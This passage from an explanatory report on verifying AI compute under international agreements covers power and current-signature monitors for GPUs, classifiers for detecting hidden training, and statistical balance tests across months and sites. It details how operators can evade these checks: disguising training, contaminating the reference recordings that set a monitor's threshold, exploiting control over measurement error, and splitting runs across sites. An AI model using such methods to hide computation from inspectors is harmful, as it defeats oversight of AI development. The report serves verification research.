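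When the A100 processed one text at a time, it spent most of its time waiting for data from memory. Its MFU was 0.4 per cent, yet it drew 189 watts. The largest batch raised the MFU about seventyfold but the power by only 62 per cent. An operator could therefore claim to be running a legitimate job that uses plenty of electricity and performs few operations, and an inspector without further evidence would have to accept that explanation.

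Measurements of entire servers show a similar flattening. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, studied servers with eight H100 chips. Each drew about 1.8 kilowatts when idle and 8.4 in a stress test. Training runs averaged at most 7.8 kilowatts, or 76 per cent of the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. Their model predicts power from the number of operations per training step, and the predicted power levels off as that number rises. Its average error in predicting the energy of training runs was about 11 per cent, and 5 per cent on four runs it had not been fitted to. Because the curve is nearly flat for large jobs, a small error in power corresponds to a very large difference in computation. Two runs that adapted the same 70-billion-parameter model had the same estimated number of operations per step on each server, but servers averaged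 7.7 kilowatts in one and 5.9 in the other, which lasted only about two minutes.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) recorded the power drawn by chips serving users. In most of its series, once a chip was fully loaded, extra requests made it run for longer without raising its power. An inspector could therefore detect the extra work from total energy but not from the power level alone. The same four-chip job drew 1.75 kilowatts and took 2.8 seconds per batch on H100s, compared with 1.70 kilowatts and 2.5 seconds on the closely related H200s, which used about 13 per cent less energy per batch. An inspector who re-executes a job should therefore use the same chip model as the operator. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists some reasons for the difference between these two platforms, including memory bandwidth, power limits and cooling.

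The effect of number format also differs between chip generations. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) ran a small language model in several formats. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers lowered average power by 4 per cent on an Nvidia Hopper chip and by 23 per cent on a newer Blackwell chip. On Blackwell chips, speed can also differ between formats with the same peak rate. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), a large model running on eight chips produced text 38 per cent faster in one 16-bit format than in another, apparently because the software handled communication or attention (the step that relates the words of a text to one another) less efficiently in the slower format.

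A calculation that draws less power can still use more energy. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared two ways of multiplying large matrices on a Blackwell GB200, directly with 32-bit numbers and by imitating 32-bit arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. The direct method drew less power but took more than twice as long, so the imitation was about 40 per cent more energy-efficient on average. An operator could honestly declare either method for the same matrix product, so the inspector would need to know which one the job used before converting its electricity use into a number of operations.

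## Can the pattern of a chip's current show that only declared work ran?

The third method of compute accounting in Baker and colleagues again counts chip-hours. The inspector records a physical signal from each chip, such as its power draw over time or the rate at which data flows in and out. A chip-hour now counts as explained only if its signal looks like that of a declared job and the inspector has verified that job by other means, such as re-execution.

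This avoids converting operations into chip-hours. At the site with 1,000 A100s, an honest training run at an MFU of 40 per cent appeared to leave 72,000 chip-hours unaccounted for because the inspector had assumed 50 per cent. If the signal matched the declared run throughout, all 360,000 chip-hours would count, however inefficient the run was. The signal might also expose an operator who had secretly found a faster way to do the declared job, because the new method could change it. The danger is that an operator might fit a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signal. Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether this is possible.

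### Two ways to build the test

A classifier learns from labelled recordings of permitted and forbidden work, then assigns each new recording to one group or the other. A signature check learns only from recordings of declared work and flags any recording that looks different from them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) credits the idea of a signature check to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried it with signals measured outside the chip.

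A classifier resembles the specialised test for a plutonium loss in period 2, which worked very well only if the operator kept to that schedule. It may fail against disguises that the inspector didn't think of. A signature check is closer to the threshold for a single balance, which the inspector can set from the behaviour of an honest plant alone. But the Neyman–Pearson lemma no longer guarantees that a signature check is the best test available, since the inspector has not specified what a violation would look like, and the check will pass hidden work that resembles declared work.

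### How well do classifiers recognise training?

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier used these readings to detect training. It classified 98.2 per cent of cases correctly, but wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, an inspector who judged a chip every 30 seconds would get about 88 false flags a day, even if the chip did only permitted work.

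They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It caught every disguise it had trained on. To estimate how well it would detect a new one, they left each family of disguises out of the training in turn. Detection stayed high for most families, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings. Before retraining, some of these had evaded that earlier classifier 94 per cent of the time. Announcing the test in the plutonium games did not disadvantage the inspector, because the operator could not control the measurement errors, but a chip operator can shape the signal, which makes a published classifier easier to evade.

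The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if hardware protects the readings from tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe senses changes in the current from outside, and could belong to the inspector.

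The study used 930 five-second recordings of chip current, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Its classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the current dips when the chip updates the model's parameters. The dip occurs because this step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

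Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier, tested on each disguise without having been trained on it, caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. Its detection rate was much lower for the fourth, which hides brief parameter updates in a long stretch of inference (95 per cent confidence interval: 48 to 88 per cent). Adding a rule that checks for the dip itself raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule after seeing the disguise, so its success is weak evidence that it would catch a new one.

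A classifier that works well on one set of recordings may not work well on another. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to his own. The one trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training ran alongside inference, but it also flagged every recording of a chip reading users' prompts, which was permitted. The one trained without disguises flagged only 2.4 per cent of those permitted recordings, but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Kimpson's rebuilt classifiers were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on the original recordings, which may partly explain these errors. Still, an inspector could not have predicted from the training data whether a classifier would raise false alarms or miss hidden training.

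### A check fitted only to declared work

Kimpson also used a current probe on an H200, recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model of 168 million parameters, ran it for users, did non-AI work or sat idle. The declared work was idling and the two stages of serving a model, which are reading prompts and generating text.

He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features, such as how the signal's strength divides between frequencies. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current. He then trained an algorithm called an isolation forest on declared windows. It repeatedly splits the windows at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual window gets a high score because it takes few splits to separate it from the rest.

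The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. A single window can exceed it by chance, so the monitor sounds an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows do.

The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows containing training, including training under five kinds of disguise, although it had learned from none of them. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about 5 seconds. But an alarm was already sounding when 47 of the episodes began. He counted these as detected because the monitor was mostly quiet in the gaps between episodes. The 99.9 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the 188 episodes, because it comes from recordings that he had used while developing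 the method.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Nearly all of that time was idle, and only 28 minutes were spent serving users. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

For a whole site's balance, the number of alarms matters less than the time they cover. If one alarm per 8.35 idle hours were typical, the 45,600 idle chip-hours at the 1,000-chip site would produce about 5,500 alarms a month, too many to investigate individually. But the check flagged only 0.1 per cent of idle windows and 0.6 per cent of windows spent generating text. Counting all flagged time as unexplained would add about 50 chip-hours from idling and 1,300 from the 212,400 chip-hours of service, which is little compared with the 36,000 already unaccounted for.

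An alarm means that the chip's work differs from the declaration, whether or not the chip is training a model. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Detecting such work is useful for a balance, which has to account for every kind of use, but the inspector still has to find out what the chip did.

Kimpson also fitted a classifier to data from the same chip, including examples of training. It too detected all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the 28 minutes of service, so the experiment doesn't show that a signature check detects more than a classifier. The signature check's advantage is that it needed no examples of training. Its margin was thin, however, because the threshold was 0.629 and the hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658.

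### What if the reference recording is wrong?

The check uses recordings of declared work as its reference, both to teach the algorithm what is normal and to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when the recordings used for either purpose are wrong.

| Recordings that teach what is normal | Recordings that set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, reading prompts, idling | Generating text, idling | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
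| Generating text | Generating text | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text, idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, nobody recorded the chip idling, so idling looks abnormal and sets off the alarm almost constantly. The monitor is useless, but the inspector can see that something is wrong. In the third row, the algorithm still treats idling as abnormal and gives idle windows very high scores, but those windows now help set the threshold. The threshold rises above their scores and those of hidden training, so the monitor stops raising alarms.

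An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training a model while the inspector records what is supposed to be declared work. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the recorded windows exceed, so it rises into the range of training scores if slightly more than 5 per cent of the windows come from training. When Kimpson added 18 training windows, or 90 seconds, to the 340 that set the threshold, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. When the false-alarm rate was set at 1 per cent instead of 5, four windows were enough. A stricter limit on false alarms therefore makes the threshold easier to corrupt, as well as making hidden work harder to detect.

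If the other part of the reference includes training, the algorithm learns to classify training as normal. When one kind of training made up 7 per cent of those recordings, the check completely missed another run of that kind, though it still caught a different kind.

The plutonium operator who adjusted the reference weight did much the same thing. In both cases the operator corrupts the standard of comparison, so every later measurement agrees with the false account. An inspector can guard against a false weight by bringing a certified one, but there is no certified reference for the current that a particular job draws on a particular chip. Inspectors could record the job on their own chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but the signature would have to carry over to the operator's chips. Kimpson compares the problem to warhead verification, in which inspectors compare an object with a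 recorded template of a real warhead. The hard part is establishing that the template came from a real warhead.

His main remedy is for the inspector to witness the reference recordings under conditions in which the operator cannot train. The recordings should cover several sessions, because the signal changes from day to day. When the reference came from about four minutes of one recording, the check flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The inspector should also hold back some recordings of declared work to test whether the check accepts them.

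The inspector can test for a silent failure by running known training on the chip. The monitor in the third row flagged only 0.17 per cent of windows of known training, against 100 per cent for the working monitor, so one test run would have exposed the fault. But after the 18 contaminating windows had raised the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of openly run training and missed the hidden run. The test runs must therefore resemble declared work as closely as hidden training would, which means the inspector has to imagine some disguises even if the signature check was chosen to avoid doing so.

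### What would a site with many chips and jobs change?

The experiment used one chip, one small model and an operator who did not adapt the disguises to the check. It also left out the disguise that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. An operator serving many models under varying demand would have to declare many more kinds of work, and each would need its own recordings. Each added kind of work widens what counts as normal, which could leave more room for hidden work, but Kimpson did not test how the check scales.

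Training is the largest entry in the balance of the 1,000-chip site, so the reference would have to include recordings of the declared training run. The contamination experiment suggests that the check might then accept an undeclared run as readily as the declared one if both trained in the same way. None of these studies tests whether two such runs can be told apart by their current.

Baker and colleagues expect that a precise account might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Sampling would be cheaper. As in the search for dummy chips, 59 probes placed at random would very probably cover at least one of 50 chips doing hidden work. But the operator can see which cables have clamps and would run the hidden work on other chips, so the inspector would have to disguise which chips have working probes.

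A meter on the whole site would need far less equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a site's power draw and looked for the cycle that training produces. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. The speed of this cycle drifts, so the method searches each five-minute recording for the strongest slowly changing frequency. They set the threshold for detecting training using simulated sites where inference had replaced the main training run.

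At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. A meter that reports once a minute could give an energy total but would not show the rhythm.

Of eight disguises, only making the steps of training extremely irregular worked well. The strongest form of this disguise hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. It did not slow the chips, but in trials with a small model, training took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. A hidden run would therefore need almost twice as many chip-hours, which would make it easier to find in the balance.

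To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues compared each recording with 5,000 recordings simulated without a main training run, and converted each comparison into a number that multiplies a running score. The score starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when it passes 1,000. An unremarkable recording lowers the score by about 30 per cent, while one more suspicious than all 5,000 simulated recordings multiplies it by about 35. Two recordings that suspicious are therefore enough to set off the alarm if they are the first two, but more are needed once unremarkable recordings have lowered the score. In theory, if the errors in successive recordings are independent, this keeps the chance of accusing an honest operator below 0.1 per cent, however long the inspector watches.

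The test caught 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs within a day. The chance of detection averaged 27 per cent every five minutes, which would normally be enough to expose any run within hours, but it varied widely between runs. Runs with certain rhythms triggered hardly more detections than inference did. For about one run in eight, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not help.

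All of these figures come from simulated power, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements to check their model of inference against. Other regular work can produce a similar rhythm, and batteries that smooth a site's demand to help the grid could remove the rhythm unless the inspector puts the meter between the batteries and the chips. The method also cannot tell a declared training run from an undeclared one or measure a run's size, so it is most useful at sites that declare no training.

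## Does the multi-period test still work for a data centre?

An inspector who balances a data centre's compute every month can, like a plutonium inspector, judge each month separately or add the months up. The right choice depends on how the errors in different months are related, and that relationship differs between computing and plutonium. The calculations below are original to this reference and apply the plutonium game to computing, using invented error sizes.

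### A balance without a stock

In each of n periods, the inspector uses a site's active chip-hours and an assumed MFU to estimate how many operations it performed, then subtracts the operations accounted for in verified declarations. Suppose the inspector also subtracts the small remainder that an honest site leaves on average, so that the expected result is zero if the operator is honest. A dishonest operator performs M undeclared operations in total and chooses how to divide them among the periods. The inspector waits for all n results before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

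Neighbouring plutonium balances are negatively correlated because the stocktaking that ends one period also begins the next. Executed operations leave no stock, so compute balances lack this negative correlation. Only errors that the inspector repeats every month, such as a wrong MFU, still correlate the results, and they do so positively because they shift every month's result in the same direction.

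Let s_r be the standard deviation of the independent error in one period, and s_c that of the shared error. Every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is then s_r² + s_c², and every other entry is s_c². With three periods, s_r = 1 and s_c = 2, the matrix is

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Period 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Period 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In the plutonium game, the operator did best to divide the diversion in proportion to the row sums. Here every row adds up to 13, so the operator does best with an even split. The inspector's best reply is again to add up the balances, and

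variance of the sum = n s_r² + n² s_c²

which is 3 + 36 = 39 in the example. The standard deviation from independent errors grows with the square root of n, while the part from the shared error grows with n itself.

If the site does more work in some months than in others and the shared error dominates, the operator should hide the same percentage of each month's work. A hidden job that takes up 5 per cent of every month's compute looks exactly like an MFU estimate that is 5 per cent too high.

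### One site over one year

Take a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At an MFU of 40 per cent, it performs

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) = 1.25 × 10^27 operations a year

or about 1.04 × 10^26 a month. Suppose the goal quantity is 10^26 and alpha is 5 per cent. A 5 per cent error in the estimated compute corresponds to a true MFU of 38 or 42 per cent instead of 40.

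If all twelve months share this error, its standard deviation over the year is 5 per cent of the annual total, or 6.24 × 10^25, and

detection probability = Phi(10^26 / (6.24 × 10^25) − 1.645) = 48%

If each month has an independent error of 5 per cent, the standard deviation for the year is only √12 × 5.2 × 10^24, or 1.8 × 10^25. The detection probability is then over 99.9 per cent. To detect the run with a probability of 95 per cent, the inspector needs a standard deviation for the year of at most 10^26 / 3.29, which is about 2.4 per cent of the year's compute.

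The operator may also spread the training run over more than a year. If the shared error persists, the detection probability falls from 48 per cent to 20 per cent for a two-year run and 13 per cent for a three-year run. With independent errors, it would still be about 99 per cent for a two-year run. However, a model that took three years to train in secret might be out of date when it was finished. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms and data rapidly raise what a given amount of training compute can achieve.

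### What should the goal quantity be?

The 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on the amount needed to make a bomb. Compute has no comparable figure, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals for international thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, while *How to Catch a GPU* lists two proposals that would prohibit only runs above 10^27 operations.

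Three values between these extremes can serve as examples.

- 10^26 operations was the reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 would initially have covered models above the same figure.
- 10^25 is the current threshold in the EU AI Act.
- 10^24 is the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. It would prohibit larger training runs and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.

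The two laws and the bill do not involve a yearly balance, so this section uses their figures only as examples of how large an undeclared run an inspector might want to detect.

The result also depends on the size of the site. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, reports in *Colossus 2* that the site of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing capacity of about 1.11 million H100s in August 2026. Its chips belong to the company SpaceXAI. The site was among the largest by power in November 2026, at about 946 megawatts against 1,037 for Amazon's New Carlisle site, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At an MFU of 40 per cent, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.39 × 10^28 operations a year.

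| Site | Goal | Time the site needs to perform it | Detection, shared error of 5% | Detection, independent monthly errors of 5% | Total error needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 10^26 | 29 days | 48% | over 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^25 | 2.9 days | 7% | 14% | 0.24% |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^24 | 7 hours | 5.2% | 5.6% | 0.024% |
| Colossus 2 | 10^26 | 2.6 days | 7% | 13% | 0.22% |
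| Colossus 2 | 10^25 | 6.3 hours | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.022% |
| Colossus 2 | 10^24 | 38 minutes | 5.0% | 5.1% | 0.0022% |

The annual sum is of much use to the inspector only in the first row. With a shared error of 5 per cent, looking for 10^26 operations at Colossus 2 is about as hopeless as looking for 8 kg of plutonium in an annual throughput of eight tonnes. A treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations would have to rely on other evidence, and Scher and colleagues plan for this. They would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and would initially give inspectors continuous physical access. *How to Catch a GPU* also lists their proposal's separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the further training of a finished base model. The smaller site could perform that many operations in 42 minutes.

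The inspector's task is also getting harder. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100s. If the goal and the percentage error stay fixed, M/sigma at the largest site halves every seven months. Epoch AI projects that one site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Detecting 10^26 operations there with 95 per cent probability would require a total error of about 0.07 per cent.

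Raising the goal as sites grow would avoid this. The EU AI Act provides for updating its threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require raising the threshold as developers train larger ones. But an agreement meant to prevent a certain level of capability would have to lower its goal over time, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. For such an agreement, bigger sites and better algorithms both reduce M/sigma.

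Growth during the year causes a further difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 doubled from 556,000 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents between April and June 2026. At an MFU of 40 per cent, the added chips can perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations a week. If an inspector got the chips' start date wrong by one week, the resulting error would be larger than the highest goal in the table.

Some proposals limit the rate of computation as well as the total. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one that prohibits rates above 10^19 operations per second and another that sets the limit at 10^20. The 100,000-chip site has a peak rate of 9.9 × 10^19, about ten times the first limit and just below the second. If a limit applies to a site's peak rate, the inspector can check it by counting the chips, without knowing their MFU.

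### Short runs are easier to find

The sum test guarantees a minimum detection probability whatever schedule the operator chooses, but monthly balances can be much more likely to detect a short run. Suppose the 100,000-chip site has an independent error of 1 per cent each month and a shared error of 5 per cent, and the operator hides 10^25 operations. If the operator spreads them evenly over the year, the sum test has a 7 per cent chance of detecting them.

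If the operator performs all of them in March, the inspector can compare March with the other months. The shared error raises or lowers every month alike, so it largely cancels. March stands out by nearly ten times the independent error of 1.04 × 10^24, so detection is almost certain even if the inspector does not know which month to suspect. If the run lasts three consecutive months, an inspector who tests all ten possible three-month stretches, with an overall alpha of 5 per cent, still has about a 99 per cent chance of detecting it.

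Frequent balances therefore constrain an operator in a hurry, much as the residual tests did for plutonium, but not one willing to start in the first month and work at a constant rate. The comparison also assumes that the MFU error stays the same all year. At a real site, the MFU may change whenever the operator starts training a different model, and an inspector could mistake that change for a hidden job, or a hidden job for such a change.

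### When the operator knows the error

The 48 per cent for a run of 10^26 is an average over all the errors the inspector might have made. This average does not apply to the operator, because it knows its own MFU.

Suppose the inspector announces an assumed MFU of 40 per cent and an alarm threshold of 1.645 × 6.24 × 10^25, or about 1.03 × 10^26 operations. An operator whose true MFU is 42 per cent performs 5 per cent more operations than the inspector estimates, so it can hide 10^26 operations and leave a remainder of only 3.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If an operator whose true MFU is 38 per cent hid the same number, the remainder would be 1.62 × 10^26 and trigger the alarm, so that operator will not try to hide them.

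If the shared error is the only error, every operator can work out beforehand whether it would be caught. About 52 per cent could hide the run safely. If the other 48 per cent stay honest, the inspector detects none of the violations.

This undermines the earlier argument that a modest detection probability can be enough to deter cheating. An AI operator that knows the inspector's error can tell in advance whether it will be caught, which the plutonium operator could not. Announcing the test did no harm in the plutonium game, but here it lets the operator work out whether it is safe to cheat. Keeping the assumed MFU secret would restore some uncertainty, although an operator could probably guess it from the figures that similar sites achieve.

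### When the operator controls the error

An operator who can also choose how efficiently its declared jobs run does not have to rely on chance to hide work. The error then has a highest and a lowest value but no probability distribution. Let R be the difference between the largest and the smallest remainder that an honest operator's choices could produce over the year. An inspector who does not want to accuse honest operators can raise an alarm only if the remainder is above the largest of these remainders. Kimpson and colleagues use the same rule for electricity. A dishonest operator runs its declared jobs so that they would leave the smallest honest remainder, and fills this gap of R with hidden work.

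If there is no random error, the test becomes a bound. The inspector never detects a hidden run smaller than R and always detects a larger one. If independent errors with a total standard deviation of sigma remain, and the inspector limits false alarms to alpha even for the least favourable honest operator, then

detection probability = Phi((M − R)/sigma − z)

for an operator who uses the whole range. For 95 per cent detection with an alpha of 5 per cent, M must be at least R + 3.29 sigma. When R is larger than M, reducing sigma actually lowers the detection probability, because chance becomes less likely to push a hidden run over the threshold.

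The electricity measurements give an idea of how large R might be. Under the strictest set of conditions that Kimpson and colleagues priced, the bound on covert work was 0.059 of a chip's capacity at peak rate. The 100,000-chip site could perform 3.12 × 10^27 operations a year at peak, so the same share would be

0.059 × 3.12 × 10^27 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations

This is nearly twice the goal of 10^26 and about 15 per cent of the work the site does at an MFU of 40 per cent. For Colossus 2 the figure is 2.0 × 10^27. If the inspector could measure the chips' overhead power through a trusted channel on site, the bound of 0.030 would lower the figure for the smaller site to 9.4 × 10^25, just under the goal.

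These figures are only illustrative, because the bound comes from individual A100 chips, not from a site full of H100s. Kimpson and colleagues leave open what the bound would be for a whole facility, partly because the chips share power and cooling equipment, and partly because the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over chips and number formats. The figure of 0.059 is also the worst case over all levels of declared work, reached when the declared job uses about 97 per cent of peak capacity. At 40 per cent, their formula gives about 0.048, or 1.5 × 10^26 operations a year. However, one of the conditions is that the chips' clock speed is known, and they found no ready-to-use equipment that could meet it.

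R grows in proportion to the length of the period, as a shared error does, but the operator can vary it from month to month. Comparing March with the other months exposed a short run because the shared error was constant. An operator who controls the error can run its declared jobs with settings that use more electricity in ordinary months and less in March, so that March's total looks normal. One month's share of the 1.8 × 10^26 operations is about 1.5 × 10^25, so the operator could hide a run of 10^25 in a single month, which the monthly comparison would almost certainly have caught if the error had been constant.

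### Splitting a run between sites

Suppose an operator has ten sites of 100,000 chips and performs 10^25 undeclared operations at each. The total is again 10^26. The table assumes a year-long error of 5 per cent at each site and an overall alpha of 5 per cent.

| How the inspector tests | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| Whole run at one site, only that site tested | 48% |
| Split over ten sites, each tested separately | 8% |
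| Split over ten sites, results added, errors independent between sites | 13% |
| Split over ten sites, results added, same error at every site | 7% |

The first three rows assume that errors are independent across sites, and the fourth assumes that the inspector applied the same wrong MFU everywhere. Adding up the sites helps only a little, because the hidden run stays the same size while the legitimate work around it grows tenfold. Ten sites with the same error are in effect one site with a million chips, so the result is close to that for Colossus 2.

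The mathematics is the same as in the multi-period game, with sites in place of months, so adding the results is still the inspector's best protection against an operator who splits the run optimally. The optimal split can be uneven. If two sites have independent errors and the standard deviation at one is three times that at the other, the operator puts nine-tenths of the hidden work at the site with the larger error. A single badly measured site can therefore make the total for all of them unreliable. Ranges under the operator's control add up without cancelling, so an operator with ten sites at 1.8 × 10^26 each could hide 1.8 × 10^27.

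The inspector also has to decide which sites to add together. Epoch AI lists the developer Anthropic as a user of sites that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the data-centre company Fluidstack. Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor. An inspector who added up sites by owner could therefore miss a run that one developer had split between several owners' sites. Under a treaty between states, the inspector would need a total for each state. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power, more than ten times that of Colossus 2. If their chips were about as efficient as those in Colossus 2, 10^26 operations would be less than a thousandth of what they could perform in a year.

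Estimates made from outside a site cannot replace missing inspections. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of a site's power capacity, based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are lognormal, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 26 per cent. An inspector relying on these estimates alone would have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting 10^26 hidden operations at the 100,000-chip site. Capacity also overstates use, since a site's average draw is typically 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity.

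Part of the run may take place outside the inspected sites. If the inspector follows the advice of Baker and colleagues and allows for half of it running on hidden chips, the goal at the 100,000-chip site falls to 5 × 10^25 operations and the detection probability drops from 48 to 20 per cent. When the goal is low, even clusters that a treaty permits can matter. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At an MFU of 40 per cent, five such groups could put 10^24 operations into one model in a year, if they could train it jointly.

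### Which improvements help

Suppose the 100,000-chip site has an independent error of 5 per cent each month and a shared error of 5 per cent, and the goal is 10^26. The detection probability is then 46 per cent. Eliminating the independent error would raise it to only 48 per cent, while halving the shared error would raise it to 87 per cent. These figures and those below assume the operator does not know the shared error.

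More frequent meter readings, shorter balance periods and a larger random sample of re-executed segments reduce only the independent error, by giving more errors that can cancel. They do not correct for an assumed MFU that is wrong all year, or for a trusted cluster that always re-executes segments 5 per cent faster than the operator's cluster.

To reduce the shared error, the inspector has to check the conversion rate itself, for example by timing a witnessed job on the site's own chips. Estimating a separate rate for each kind of job can also help. If the site runs four kinds of job in equal amounts and the errors in the four rates are independent, a year-long error of 5 per cent in each rate gives a shared error of 2.5 per cent in the total. With the monthly error still at 5 per cent, the detection probability is again 87 per cent. Averaging two methods, perhaps one based on chip-hours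 and one on electricity, gives a detection probability of 68 per cent if their year-long errors of 5 per cent are independent and the monthly error stays the same. Neither approach brings these gains if all the estimates rely on the same mistaken model of the hardware. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best achievable utilisation, and its power signature, among the problems that still need research.

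If the operator controls the error, estimating its average more accurately helps little, so the inspector has to restrict what the operator can do or directly observe what the operator does. Locking the chips' clock speed, fixing the number format and measuring overhead power on site all reduce R. To guarantee detection of 10^26 hidden operations in a year, the inspector would have to get R below 3.2 per cent of peak capacity at the 100,000-chip site and below 0.3 per cent at Colossus 2.

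## What happens after the books fail to balance?

An alarm only starts an investigation. In the simplest game, the investigation finds the truth at once. At nuclear plants, investigations have sometimes taken years, and some never reached an answer.

### Plutonium in the glove boxes

In May 1994, Japanese officials confirmed that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside equipment at a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai. Material that builds up this way is called hold-up. According to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), the plutonium had settled as dust in 17 glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling plutonium. A spokesman for the operator said the company had never expected so much to stick.

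Much of the detail comes from parties with an interest in the case. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) reproduces a statement by North Korea, which was then under pressure to account for its own plutonium. The statement quotes press reports and a letter from the director of the Nuclear Control Institute, for which Miller had written his criticism of safeguards in 1990. The director wrote that the 70 kg was about nine significant quantities and 10 per cent of the plant's annual throughput, and that the IAEA had told Japan a clean-out was necessary because the hold-up exceeded the agency's limits. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the institute wanted the US State Department to seek the plant's shutdown. By North Korea's account, the IAEA replied that it already knew about the plutonium, which remained under safeguards.

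Whether the plutonium was ever missing depends on how the accountant treats hold-up. Leaving hold-up out of the closing stock produces a shortfall of 70 kg. The letter's figures imply a throughput of about 700 kg a year, so at the IAEA's standard of 0.5 per cent, the standard deviation for one year is 3.5 kg. The plant had been running since 1988, and even if the same systematic error had recurred in each of six years, the standard deviation of the total would be only 21 kg. That is less than a third of the shortfall, so measurement error alone would be a poor explanation.

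The accountant can instead measure the hold-up with neutron detectors and add it to the closing stock. The shortfall then disappears, but the uncertainty grows. A Japanese newspaper quoted in the North Korean statement gave the detectors' error as 5 to 10 per cent, or 3.5 to 7 kg on 70 kg. If this is a standard deviation and there are no other errors, an inspector using an alpha of 5 per cent would detect the removal of 8 kg with a probability of 74 per cent at the smaller error and 31 per cent at the larger. These figures support the institute director's statement that the IAEA could not rule out, with the confidence it required, the diversion of a significant quantity.

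None of this is evidence that anybody took plutonium. Jinzaburo Takagi, a physicist who led a Japanese non-governmental group on nuclear issues, thought diversion unlikely. But he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not establish exactly where the plutonium was. An honest operator therefore has its own reasons to want the discrepancy resolved.

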